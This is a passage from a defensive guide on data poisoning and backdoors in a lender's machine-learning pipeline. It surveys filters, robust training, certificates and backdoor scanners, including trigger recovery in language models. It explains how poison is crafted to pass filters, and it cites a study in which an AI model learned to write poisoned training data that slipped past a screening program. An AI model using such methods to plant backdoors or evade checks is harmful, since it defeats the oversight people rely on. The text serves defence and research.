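The table applies the controls to four cases at the lender. The leaked key belongs to the upload program. The over-broad service account belongs to a reporting program that needs only read access. The insider is the engineer who corrects loan files, and the supplier is a credit agency that delivers falsified histories.

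| Control | Leaked key | Over-broad service account | Authorised insider | Poisoned supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities for reading and writing | No help | Removes the unneeded permission | No help | No help |
| Short-lived credentials | Shorten the opportunity | Little help | No help | No help |
| Blocked public access | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Object versioning | Keeps the original | Keeps the original | Keeps the original unless the engineer can delete it | Keeps the false data |
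| Write-once retention | Protects the original | Protects the original | Protects the original | Protects the false data |
| Write log | Records the upload program | Records the reporting program | Records the engineer | Records a normal delivery |
| Second person's approval | Helps if the key can't bypass it | Helps if the account can't bypass it | Requires a colleague's consent | Helps only if the colleague checks the facts |
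| Signed hash list | Detects changes to listed files | Detects changes to listed files | Detects them unless the engineer can also sign | No help |
| Quarantine and testing | No help | No help | No help | Helps if the tests find the false data |

Blocking public access protects against open buckets, so it doesn't help in any of these cases. Providers turn on this control by default more often than any other.

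The first column of the hash list doesn't protect against a file that was replaced before it was hashed. A thief with the upload program's key could wait until the first of the month and deliver a false August file in place of the real one, and the hashing program would sign it like any other file. The lender can reduce this risk by computing and signing the hash earlier, in the software where staff close the loans, because the thief would then have to break into that software as well.

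Even with earlier signing, a dishonest employee in collections could mark an unpaid loan "repaid" before the software signs the file. A signature shows who vouched for the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. NSA and its partners make the same point about content credentials (signed information about where a picture or document came from), which give context but can't establish whether the content is "true". They also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, but a credit agency that hasn't noticed an intruder could honestly sign such a statement.

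The lender can make some false entries harder to create by requiring two sources to agree. Its bank could send signed payment records directly to the training system, which would accept the label "repaid" only if the payments added up to the amount owed. An employee in collections could then no longer change the label on their own. But the bank has no record of whether a borrower applied by post or wanted the money for dental work, so an employee could still plant a trigger by falsifying those fields on loans that really were repaid.

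## How to look for poisoned records before training

The lender's signature on the July file protects its loan records from later changes, but an employee may have falsified some of them before the lender signed. The lender has to examine the records themselves to find the false ones. NSA and its partners recommend filtering out suspicious records before every training run, including runs that only update an existing model.

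### Duplicates and impossible values

The simplest program compares all the rows and keeps one of each identical set. The lender already does this, but an attacker can get around it by making each copy slightly different (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). NSA and its partners therefore suggest also searching for near-duplicates. That is harder with loans, because many honest borrowers have similar records, such as people in their thirties who borrow about $9,000 for a used car. Removing exact copies is still worthwhile, since in insurance-fraud tests by Kühlem and colleagues, boosted trees learned from identical copies but not from varied ones.

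A range check rejects any row with a value outside fixed limits. The lender could reject incomes below zero, or loans that closed before they began. The limits should come from the lender's own rules or an older file. If they came from the July file, a planted value that was the highest in that file would set the upper limit and pass the check.

Such a check stops only careless attackers. It would reject the out-of-range triggers that Pleiter and colleagues tested, but not their triggers made of common values. The newer attack by Tajalli and colleagues keeps every number within the range already in the data and replaces categories only with existing ones.

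### Comparison with the previous snapshot

A lender can compare this month's files with last month's snapshot. Loans that closed years ago should not have changed, apart from approved corrections, and row hashes will show any that have. New loans have no earlier version, so the lender compares counts instead.

Suppose an intruder adds 50 false loans to the July file, all for dental work, with a 30-month term and an application sent by post. If 5% of loans are normally for dental work, a file of 2,000 contains about 100 of them, give or take about 10 by chance, so a count of 150 stands out. The combination of all three traits stands out even more, because it normally appears about once in 20 files and now appears at least 50 times in one.

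A computer can count every combination, so nobody needs to know in advance which one to check. A table with 20 fields has 1,140 sets of three fields, and if each field has 10 possible values, that makes 1.14 million combinations. A jump from no records to 50 in one month would be far beyond chance in any of them, but it would not prove an attack, because the lender might have started working with a chain of dentists in July.

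If the intruder adds two such loans a month instead, counting helps little, because many rare combinations turn up twice in a month by chance. Planting 50 loans this way takes 25 months, so to notice the pattern the lender has to compare the files with a snapshot from two years ago as well as last month's.

### Slow poisoning and drift

An attacker who poisons records gradually can evade the rule of thumb from NSA and its partners, which treats gradual change as a sign of drift and abrupt change as a sign of an attack.

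Each monthly file contains about 40 motorcycle loans to borrowers under 25, about 8 of which defaulted. Suppose an employee in collections marks 5 of the 8 as "repaid" every month before the file reaches storage, leaving 3 recorded defaults. An unaltered file would have 3 or fewer defaults by chance about once in 35 months, so no single file looks alarming. If each new file replaces the oldest of the 50 in use, the employee has falsified 105 labels after 21 months. That lowers the group's recorded default rate from 20% to just under 15%, and the lender starts approving these applicants.

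If the lender added up the defaults recorded in all 21 files, it would find 63 instead of the expected 168. But the drop would look like drift, as if young motorcyclists had become better at repaying. Economic growth could produce the same figures.

The lender can tell the two explanations apart by comparing a random sample of the loans with the bank statements. Of the 777 motorcycle loans recorded as repaid in those 21 months, 105 have false labels, so checking 20 gives the lender about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. The speed of a change can therefore help the lender decide which records to check first, but it doesn't justify skipping the check.

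### Outlier removal

An outlier filter scores every record by how unusual it is and removes those with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues tested five ways of computing the score. One measures a record's distance from the average record with the same label, and another measures its distance from its nearest neighbours. A third uses a trial model's loss on each record, so it removes records that the model predicts badly.

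Tajalli and colleagues tried two common filters on tables in which they had poisoned 2% of the records. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random values and flags those that end up alone after few splits. DBSCAN groups records that have enough close neighbours and flags the ones left over.

| | Census data | Forest data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 520 | 9,296 |
| Clean records | 25,528 | 455,513 |
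| Isolation forest: poisoned records flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Isolation forest: clean records flagged | 520 | 9,296 |
| DBSCAN: poisoned records flagged | 94 | 2,123 |
| DBSCAN: clean records flagged | 14,204 | 63,079 |

The isolation forest did worse than random selection, which would find about 10 poisoned records among 520 picked from the census data. This is probably because the attack favours altered records close to the most common values in the table, so they look more ordinary than clean records do. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean census records but only 18% of the poisoned ones.

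Outlier filters work better against cruder attacks, such as the malware triggers that Utomo and colleagues made from the rarest values on file.

### Labels that disagree with similar records

Another check tests whether each record's label fits, regardless of how unusual the record is. The program finds the most similar records, for example the nearest 25, and flags the original record if most of them have a different label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a version for clean-label poisoning of images, which measures similarity between the images' representations inside a neural network.

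The method suits photographs, because pictures that look like a dog almost always have the label "dog". It works less well on loan records, because two borrowers with nearly identical forms can have different outcomes. With a default rate of 8%, a typical loan has about 2 defaults among its 25 nearest neighbours, so the check would flag nearly all of the lender's 8,000 defaults, most of which are genuine. It would miss the false "repaid" labels on the motorcycle loans, because 80% of those borrowers really did repay.

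### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned records by examining a trial model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes from each input before giving its answer. The model may label both a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons, which the activations can reveal.

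The method needs only the suspect training set, with no trusted data. The defender trains a network on it, runs every record through the network and saves the activations from the last layer before the output. For each class, a program compresses the activations to about ten numbers per record and sorts the records into two clusters.

The method always splits a class into two clusters, even when the data are clean, so the defender has to judge whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable way was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed records. The new network mostly assigned genuine records their recorded label and planted records their original class. A faster way is to compare the clusters' sizes, since clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30 in these tests. A third way is to score how cleanly the two clusters separate.

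When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pictures. The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews that ended with a planted signature.

Those tests used a lot of poison, at least 10% of the target class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, later tested the method on small photographs with 1.5% of the whole training set poisoned. The network classified 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly without any defence, and 19.7% after activation clustering and retraining. The 2021 overview also reports that the clusters do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

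The separation score can raise false alarms too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports the score for clean sets of pictures and for sets that also contained triggered pictures. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

Gradient-boosted trees have no layers of activations, so the lender would have to train a neural network just for this check. The 50 dental loans would be only about 0.05% of loans labeled "repaid", so the two clusters would more likely separate homeowners from tenants than false loans from genuine ones.

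### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same internal activity but give each record a score instead of sorting records into clusters. The defender supplies the suspect training set, a trial network and an upper limit on the number of poisoned records. For the records with a given label, the program computes their average activations and then finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The score of record i is

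$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where R(x_i) is the record's activations, R̄ is the average and v is that direction. A group of planted records with the same trigger pulls the activations in one direction, so its members should get high scores. The program removes the highest-scoring records, one and a half times as many as the assumed limit, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. It does this for every label. If the lender assumed at most 50 false loans, it would delete 75 repaid loans and 75 defaults even from clean files.

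Tran and colleagues made a network misclassify about 90% of triggered pictures by planting 250 pictures, or 5% of one class, in its training set. Their method removed many, and often all, of the planted pictures. After retraining, the network misclassified triggered pictures at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Like clustering, the method failed on the raw pictures.

Tran and colleagues also prove when this kind of separation must work. It is enough that

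$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of clean and poisoned records, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label. For the proof to apply, the two averages must be about 11σ apart when ε is 5%, and about 105σ apart when 50 of the 92,050 records labeled "repaid" are false loans. The method may still work when the averages are closer, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

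Later tests gave mixed results. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on planted pictures that did not show the trigger. The researchers told the program which class they had poisoned, gave it 800 pictures, 100 of them planted, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the planted pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the method worked well against some clean-label attacks but left most triggered pictures misclassified in three of four attacks with false labels.

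The 2025 paper *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applies the method to models trained on program code. Every attack it tested succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Pleiter and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked best of the defences they tried on tabular data. They used 64 activations from a neural network for tables, and most of the planted records had visibly different scores. But the researchers knew which records they had planted and could mark them in the charts, which a real defender couldn't do. The method mostly failed when they chose trigger values that were common among records with the target label. Even then, it still separated the planted records in the forest data, but a class without any poison showed a similar pattern, so a defender might have removed the wrong records.

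Tajalli and colleagues published an attack in 2025 that was harder to detect. They gave the program the exact poisoning rate, 2%, and used the version of their trigger they expected to be easiest to find. The program still failed to detect or remove the poison in more than 75% of cases. The main exception was the bank's marketing data, the smallest of the five tables.

### Poison built to pass the filters

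Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks, and their five filters stopped all of them. They then designed three attacks that took the filters into account, and all three got through. Even though the defender discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, adding false records equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that judges film reviews from 12% to 29%.

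The attacks work because an outlier filter compares records with each other. It is good at finding independent mistakes, such as a mistyped income, but an attacker can coordinate the false records. Fifty similar false loans are each other's nearest neighbours, so none looks isolated. If the group of false records is large enough, a trial model also learns to predict them well, so their loss is low. Filters based on distance from the average are harder to distort, because 3% of the records can barely move the average, but the attacker can keep the false records within the permitted distance.

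These attackers knew the clean training data, the training method and even the test set, and they attacked simple linear models to cause general damage. An intruder at the lender would know less. But the exact error rates matter less than the order of events, because a filter that stops every published attack may fail against the first attacker who designs poison to get past it. The same can happen when a language model screens text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model that could practise against a screening program eventually wrote training data that passed it and still made a small model misbehave.

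### Why a backdoor can look like a genuine pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can recognise backdoors in general. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label "cat", so each planted picture was a plausible photograph of a cat in a hat. The finished model was then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it.

A training set can contain a trigger that nobody planted. For example, adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a model trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, label the picture "tennis ball". An attacker could exploit this without changing any records.

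The lender could face the same problem with its 50 dental loans. An intruder may have invented them, or the lender may have made an offer through a chain of dentists, whose patients filled in paper forms and all repaid. Both cases could produce identical files, and a program that reads only the file would then have to classify them the same way.

Every detection method relies on an assumption about the attack or the clean data, and it fails when that assumption is false. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned records produce different activity inside the model than clean records do. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, so they fail on larger triggers such as hats.

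Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the data. Let g(k) measure how well a model predicts the labels of records with a given pattern when exactly k other such records are in its training set. The strength of the pattern is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or the improvement from one more record. An effective backdoor needs a steep rise somewhere, because the model must go from ignoring the trigger to obeying it. If some natural pattern that is equally common were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have as much reason to worry about it.

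To measure strength without knowing the pattern, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks per attack, each on a random half of the data (30% in one attack). They estimated how much each picture helped the networks classify each of the others, then searched for groups of pictures that strongly supported each other and removed the top 10% (20% in one case). In eight attacks, this raised the share of triggered pictures that a new network classified correctly from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

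The assumption failed at first in one attack with 5% of the pictures poisoned. A sample of half the data already contained so much poison that adding another planted picture made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by using smaller samples, but a defender who didn't know the poisoning rate might not think to do this. An older method, which assumes that planted records don't help a model classify genuine ones, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks. In one of the other two, it raised the share of triggered pictures classified correctly to only 71%.

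If one training run at the lender takes a minute, 100,000 runs would take 69 days on one computer. A hundred computers could finish in less than a day, but the lender would still have to find out whether the strongest pattern was a fraud or a successful offer.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate filter mostly flags genuine loans when poison is rare. With 50 false loans among 100,050, the share of flagged loans that are really false is

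$$\frac{50s}{50s + 100{,}000f}$$

where s is the share of false loans that the filter catches and f is the share of genuine loans that it wrongly flags. If it catches all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 1,050 loans, and only 4.8% of them are false. If it catches half, the figure is 2.4%. For half of the flagged loans to be false, a filter that caught all 50 could wrongly flag only 1 genuine loan in 2,000.

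Checking 1,050 loans at 20 minutes each takes 350 hours. Deleting them all unchecked would be quicker, but it could distort the recorded default rate even though they make up only about 1% of the data, because a filter doesn't flag genuine loans at random. A filter based on loss flags borrowers who looked sound and then defaulted. If all 1,000 wrongly flagged loans were defaults, deleting them would leave 7,000 defaults in 99,000 loans, and the recorded default rate would fall from 8% to 7.1%. In a group with a true rate of 16%, losing an eighth of the defaults would lower the recorded rate to 14.3%, and the deletion alone would lead the lender to start approving the group's applicants.

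The lender can reduce the work by keeping a list of the loans it has already checked and rechecking them only if their row hashes change. After the first round, a filter with the same error rate would wrongly flag about 20 loans in each new file of 2,000, which would take about seven hours a month to check.

Invented loans are simpler to detect because the bank never paid out money for them. A program can check all 100,050 loans against the bank's record of payouts and find the 50 that have none. An intruder would have to falsify the records of genuine loans instead to pass this check.

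## How training can limit the effect of a few records

Removing suspect records before training rarely catches every false loan. The lender can also change how it trains the model so that the remaining false loans have little effect.

### Trimmed regression

Jagielski and colleagues, whose 2018 attacks changed warfarin doses, also proposed a defence for linear models that predict a number. They called it TRIM. The owner first estimates how many of the N training records are genuine. If that number is n, the program then does the following:

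1. It fits the model to n records picked at random.
2. It computes the model's error on all N records.
3. It keeps the n records with the smallest errors and fits the model to those.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

A record that the program drops in one round can return in the next, unlike one that a filter deletes before training. The program is looking for a model θ and a set of records I that fit each other as well as possible:

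$$\min_{\theta,\, I}\; L(D^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{where } |I| = n$$

The researchers tested TRIM against their own attacks on the same three datasets and poisoning rates of up to 20%. With TRIM, the squared error stayed within 1% of the clean model's and was sometimes lower. Older methods did much worse. On the house prices, the attack multiplied one model's error by 60, and Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, made the error about three times worse than no defence.

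Huber regression did well against a different attack. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, added 2% false records to the warfarin data. Huber regression's average error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, while the average error of three other linear models rose by about 30%. A method's success against one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

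Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If there are α false records for every genuine one, the best solution to the problem above satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) L(D_{tr}, \theta^{*})$$

The right-hand side is the clean model's loss times a factor, which is 1.25 when α is 0.2. But D′ contains only a fraction 1 − α of the genuine records, here 80%, so the model could be badly wrong about the other 20%. TRIM may also stop at a suboptimal solution.

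### Where trimming fails

TRIM requires an estimate of how many records are false, a number that a real owner doesn't know. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Guesses that were too low left poison in the training set, and guesses that were too high removed useful genuine records. Both increased the error. They propose trying several guesses in turn. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming 20% as a worst case. They also warn that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially, although TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most in the original tests.

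A wrong guess about the share of false records would badly damage the lender's model. Suppose the lender assumed that 5% of its 80,000 training loans were false and dropped the 4,000 with the highest log loss. If no borrower's estimated risk is above 50%, every default has a higher loss than every repaid loan, so all 4,000 dropped loans would be defaults. The default rate in the training set would fall from 8% to 3.2%. But a motorcycle loan falsely labeled "repaid," with an estimated risk of 20%, would have a log loss of only 0.22, so the program would keep it.

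### A vote among 100 models

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, limits the influence of each record without trying to recognise the false ones. The lender's program would use a hash of each loan to assign it to one of 100 groups, then train a separate model on each group of about 800 loans. Each model would vote to approve or decline an application, and the majority would decide.

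Suppose the models vote 70 to 30 to decline a bad application. An inserted loan joins only one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 insertions the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the lender still declines. Twenty could produce a tie and 21 could reverse the decision. Fifty might therefore succeed. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that can't change the outcome is at least

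$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 70 and 30 votes, ρ is 19 or 20.

Such a proven number is called a certificate, and it holds even if the attacker knows the loans, the hash function and the training program. A random forest also predicts by vote, but it gives no such guarantee, because one record can be used to train most of its trees.

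The lender can also use the certificate on a training set that may already be poisoned. If the models vote 70 to 30 to approve an applicant, removing any 19 loans would not have changed the decision, so 19 planted loans can't have caused the approval. The lender could send applications with narrow votes to its staff. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

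A certificate covers the worst case, so an attack that exceeds its limit can still fail. If the intruder plants 50 dental loans, there is on average one for every two models, and a minimum leaf size would force that loan to share a leaf with ordinary ones. Exact copies would be useless to the intruder, because they have the same hash and all go into one group.

Each loan's group must depend only on the loan itself. If the lender assigned loans by row number, one loan inserted at the top of the file could move all the others into different groups and affect all 100 models. A preparation step that fills in missing incomes with the average of the whole file would also let one record affect every model. Levine and Feizi had to correct a shared step of this kind in the software they built on.

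### Why an altered record can cost two votes

When an intruder changes a loan's label from "default" to "repaid", the loan's hash changes too. This moves the loan from one group to another, so two models may change their votes. The 70 to 30 decision is then guaranteed to stay the same only if the intruder alters no more than 9 loans.

If the attacker can change only labels, the owner can leave the label out of the hash. A loan whose label is changed then stays in its group and affects at most one vote. In Levine and Feizi's version, each model also learns from the other groups' records without their labels, which makes the models more accurate. An intruder who can replace the lender's files can change more than labels, so the lender can't rely on this version.

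### What the vote costs in accuracy

Every additional model leaves less data for the others. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for pictures. Its last column gives the number of insertions or deletions they could certify for at least half of the test pictures.

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
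| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires many models. But on the harder tasks, adding models lowered both accuracy and the certificate, because the individual models were weaker and disagreed more often.

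Each of the lender's models would learn from about 64 defaults. With a minimum leaf size of 170, its trees could have at most four leaves. Small groups of borrowers would be affected most. The training set has 1,600 motorcycle loans, so each model would get about 16. Even if every model could separate these loans from the rest, it would decline a motorcycle loan applicant only if at least 3 of its 16 loans were defaults. With a true default rate of 20%, about 35 of the 100 models would approve the applicant by chance. A vote of 65 to 35 certifies that inserting up to 14 records could not change the decision.

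After the intruder's false labels lower the group's default rate to 14%, only about 39 models would decline, so the attack still works. An intruder who knew the groups would need far fewer false labels. About 25 models would have exactly 3 defaults among their 16 loans, and relabeling one loan in each of 16 such models would reverse the vote. The intruder would have to relabel 81 loans to succeed against a single model trained on all of them.

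Researchers have looked for better ways to divide the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by reusing each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n records to learn a task, a training set of N records can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, so there isn't much room for improvement if the conjecture is true.

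### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. The noise also limits what one false record can do. For any result that an attacker might want, changing one record can multiply its probability by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually more noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this limit once for each changed record. After k changes,

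$$P(\text{approve} \mid \tilde{D}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{approve} \mid D)$$

where D is the clean training set and D̃ the poisoned one. The same limit applies to the probability of refusal, so it can never fall to zero. Suppose a model trained on clean loans has a 1% chance of approving a certain bad applicant, and ε is 0.1.

| Records changed | Highest possible chance of approval |
|---|---|
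| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 40 | 54.6% |
| 50 | 99.3% |

The protection is good against 10 false loans but almost useless against 50. It depends only on the product of k and ε, so with an ε of 1, four records could have as much effect as 40 do here. An altered record counts as one change, whereas in Levine and Feizi's method it can change two votes. Many practical systems use a weaker form of differential privacy that allows a small additional probability δ, and an attacker who makes enough changes to the data might then succeed every time.

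The percentages apply to one training run. If the lender retrains with fresh noise every month, an applicant with a 7.4% chance each time could have a 60% chance of at least one approval within a year.

Ma and colleagues also attacked such models. With ε at 1, they changed 100 of 1,598 records of red wines and moved the model's rating of a poor wine toward a high score. The bound offers no useful protection in that case. In all their tests, however, the attacks achieved less than the bound allows. The researchers don't know whether the bound is too pessimistic or their attacks were too weak.

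### Guarantees published in 2025 and 2026

Levine and Feizi assume that a single false record can always change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute how many false labels are needed to change that vote. If each of the lender's models needed three, reversing 20 votes would take 60 false labels.

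With 10 models trained on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, half of the correctly classified test pictures were certified to stay correctly classified despite up to 219 false labels in the training set. With 1,000 models, that number fell to 173. On handwritten digits, it fell from 356 with 12 models to 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the data often did better still, and kept some certified accuracy against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the photographs. This agrees with the motorcycle example, where dividing the data helped the attacker.

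These certificates cover only false labels. They are exact for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation, and only approximate for real ones. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes another way to certify individual models, which researchers could also combine with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a way to certify ordinary, unmodified training. Computing time seriously limits exact methods, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier one could handle only a few hundred records.

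*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers an attacker who changes both the training set and the later input, as a backdoor requires. It combines noise on the input with either private training or voting. Its certificates cover only small numerical changes to the input, so they are better suited to faint marks on a picture than to a changed category on a form, such as "car" replaced with "dental work". With private training, the owner has to train many models to compute the certificate.

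Other work extends certificates to new settings. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has models vote on each token of a text, a method that might eventually help with the lender's email drafts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) deals with attackers who watch a model change and adapt their poison. The lender's voting certificate already covers such attackers if the lender retrains from scratch, because the certificate holds however the attackers choose the records.

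*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures how many training labels someone would have to change to reverse one decision. Its example is an applicant who poisons the data to get a loan. A refused applicant could also use the result to find the labels that mattered most and contest any that are wrong.

Two older results concern models more like the lender's trees. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) proved that a single tree would still recognise one picture of a seven if up to 192 of about 13,000 training records were poisoned. The proof took 90 seconds and covered about 10⁴³² possible training sets. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used boosted trees and divided the columns, rather than the rows, among the models. With 21 models, the median certificate covered changes to three columns,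 but accuracy fell from 88.1% to 65.5%. The dental trigger uses three columns, but invented loans fill in every column, so this certificate would not cover them.

### Certified numbers and attack sizes

The table compares several attacks with a voting system certified to withstand 19 inserted records. The attack sizes come from attacks on ordinary models, so an attack on a voting system might need more or fewer records.

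| Attack | Records in the training set | Covered by the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| False copy of one test case | 1 replaced | Yes |
| Smallest dental attack | 5 inserted | Yes |
| Backdoor in a neural network for forest data | 37 planted | No |
| Dental attack with a safety margin | 50 inserted | No |
| False labels on motorcycle loans | 96 altered | No |
| Shifted-value backdoor at a rate of 1% | 800 poisoned | No |

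To certify 800 insertions, the lender would need at least 1,600 models, even if they all made the same prediction. Each model would learn from 50 loans, about 4 of them defaults, which is too few to learn to judge credit.

These certificates cover far too few records to protect against an intruder who can replace a monthly file of 2,000 loans. They are better suited to protecting against a car dealer or broker who can add only a few loans at a time, but even these add up. A dealer who added two false loans a month would exceed the limit of 19 in the tenth month.

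## How to test a trained model for a backdoor and repair it

If a voting system is certified against 19 inserted loans, its guarantee doesn't hold if an intruder inserts 50, so the lender also needs a way to examine the finished model. Because the tester doesn't know the trigger, they look for a small change to the input that changes the model's answers much more than it should.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

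Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a search for image networks in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). To make a clean network read every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, someone would have to repaint much of each picture. If the network has a backdoor for speed-limit signs, covering a few pixels with the trigger is enough. For each label y_t, a program looks for the smallest patch that produces that label on nearly all clean pictures:

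$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here A pastes the pattern Δ onto picture x, and the mask m determines which pixels the pattern covers. The first term stays large while the network f gives other labels. The size of the patch is |m|. The program adjusts the weight λ until the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

It then compares the patches for all the labels. If s is the size of one patch, its anomaly index is

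$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. An unusually small patch with an index above 2 counts as a backdoor. All six backdoored networks in the tests scored above 3, and all six clean ones scored below 2. The search was slow for a network that recognised 1,283 faces, taking 5.2 hours, and it flagged 23 innocent labels along with the right one. It also failed on traffic signs when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture, because the patch for the backdoored label was then as large as the others.

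The lender can't use this test, because its model has only two outputs, approve and refuse. Two patch sizes are always equally far from their median, so both get an index of 0.67 whatever the model has learned. The search also relies on small changes in the input producing small changes in the loss, but a decision tree's estimate jumps at each split.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, later ran a competition in which teams tried to identify backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach. They score a detector by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The best reconstruction methods scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in 16 of the 17 rounds listed, and 0.71 in the other, which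 was on network traffic. But detectors that did well in one round of image tests often did poorly on models from another, so a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch a new one.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Language models make the search for a trigger much larger. Many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token phrases. One team in the competition searched for the attacker's output instead. Its program, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that output and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow. BAIT got a perfect score in the competition's language-model round.

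In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that recovers the trigger itself, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It narrows the search by getting the model to recite its own poisoned training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Backdoored models often produce training examples that contain the trigger.
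2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over a set of prompts P:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

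A low score means candidate x behaves like a trigger. The first term measures attention, the weight the model puts on one token while processing another. A real trigger works almost independently of the rest of the prompt, so the model puts little weight on it while processing the other tokens. The second term measures how varied the model's next words are, since a trigger usually narrows them to the attacker's output. The third measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the terms.

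The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

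| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
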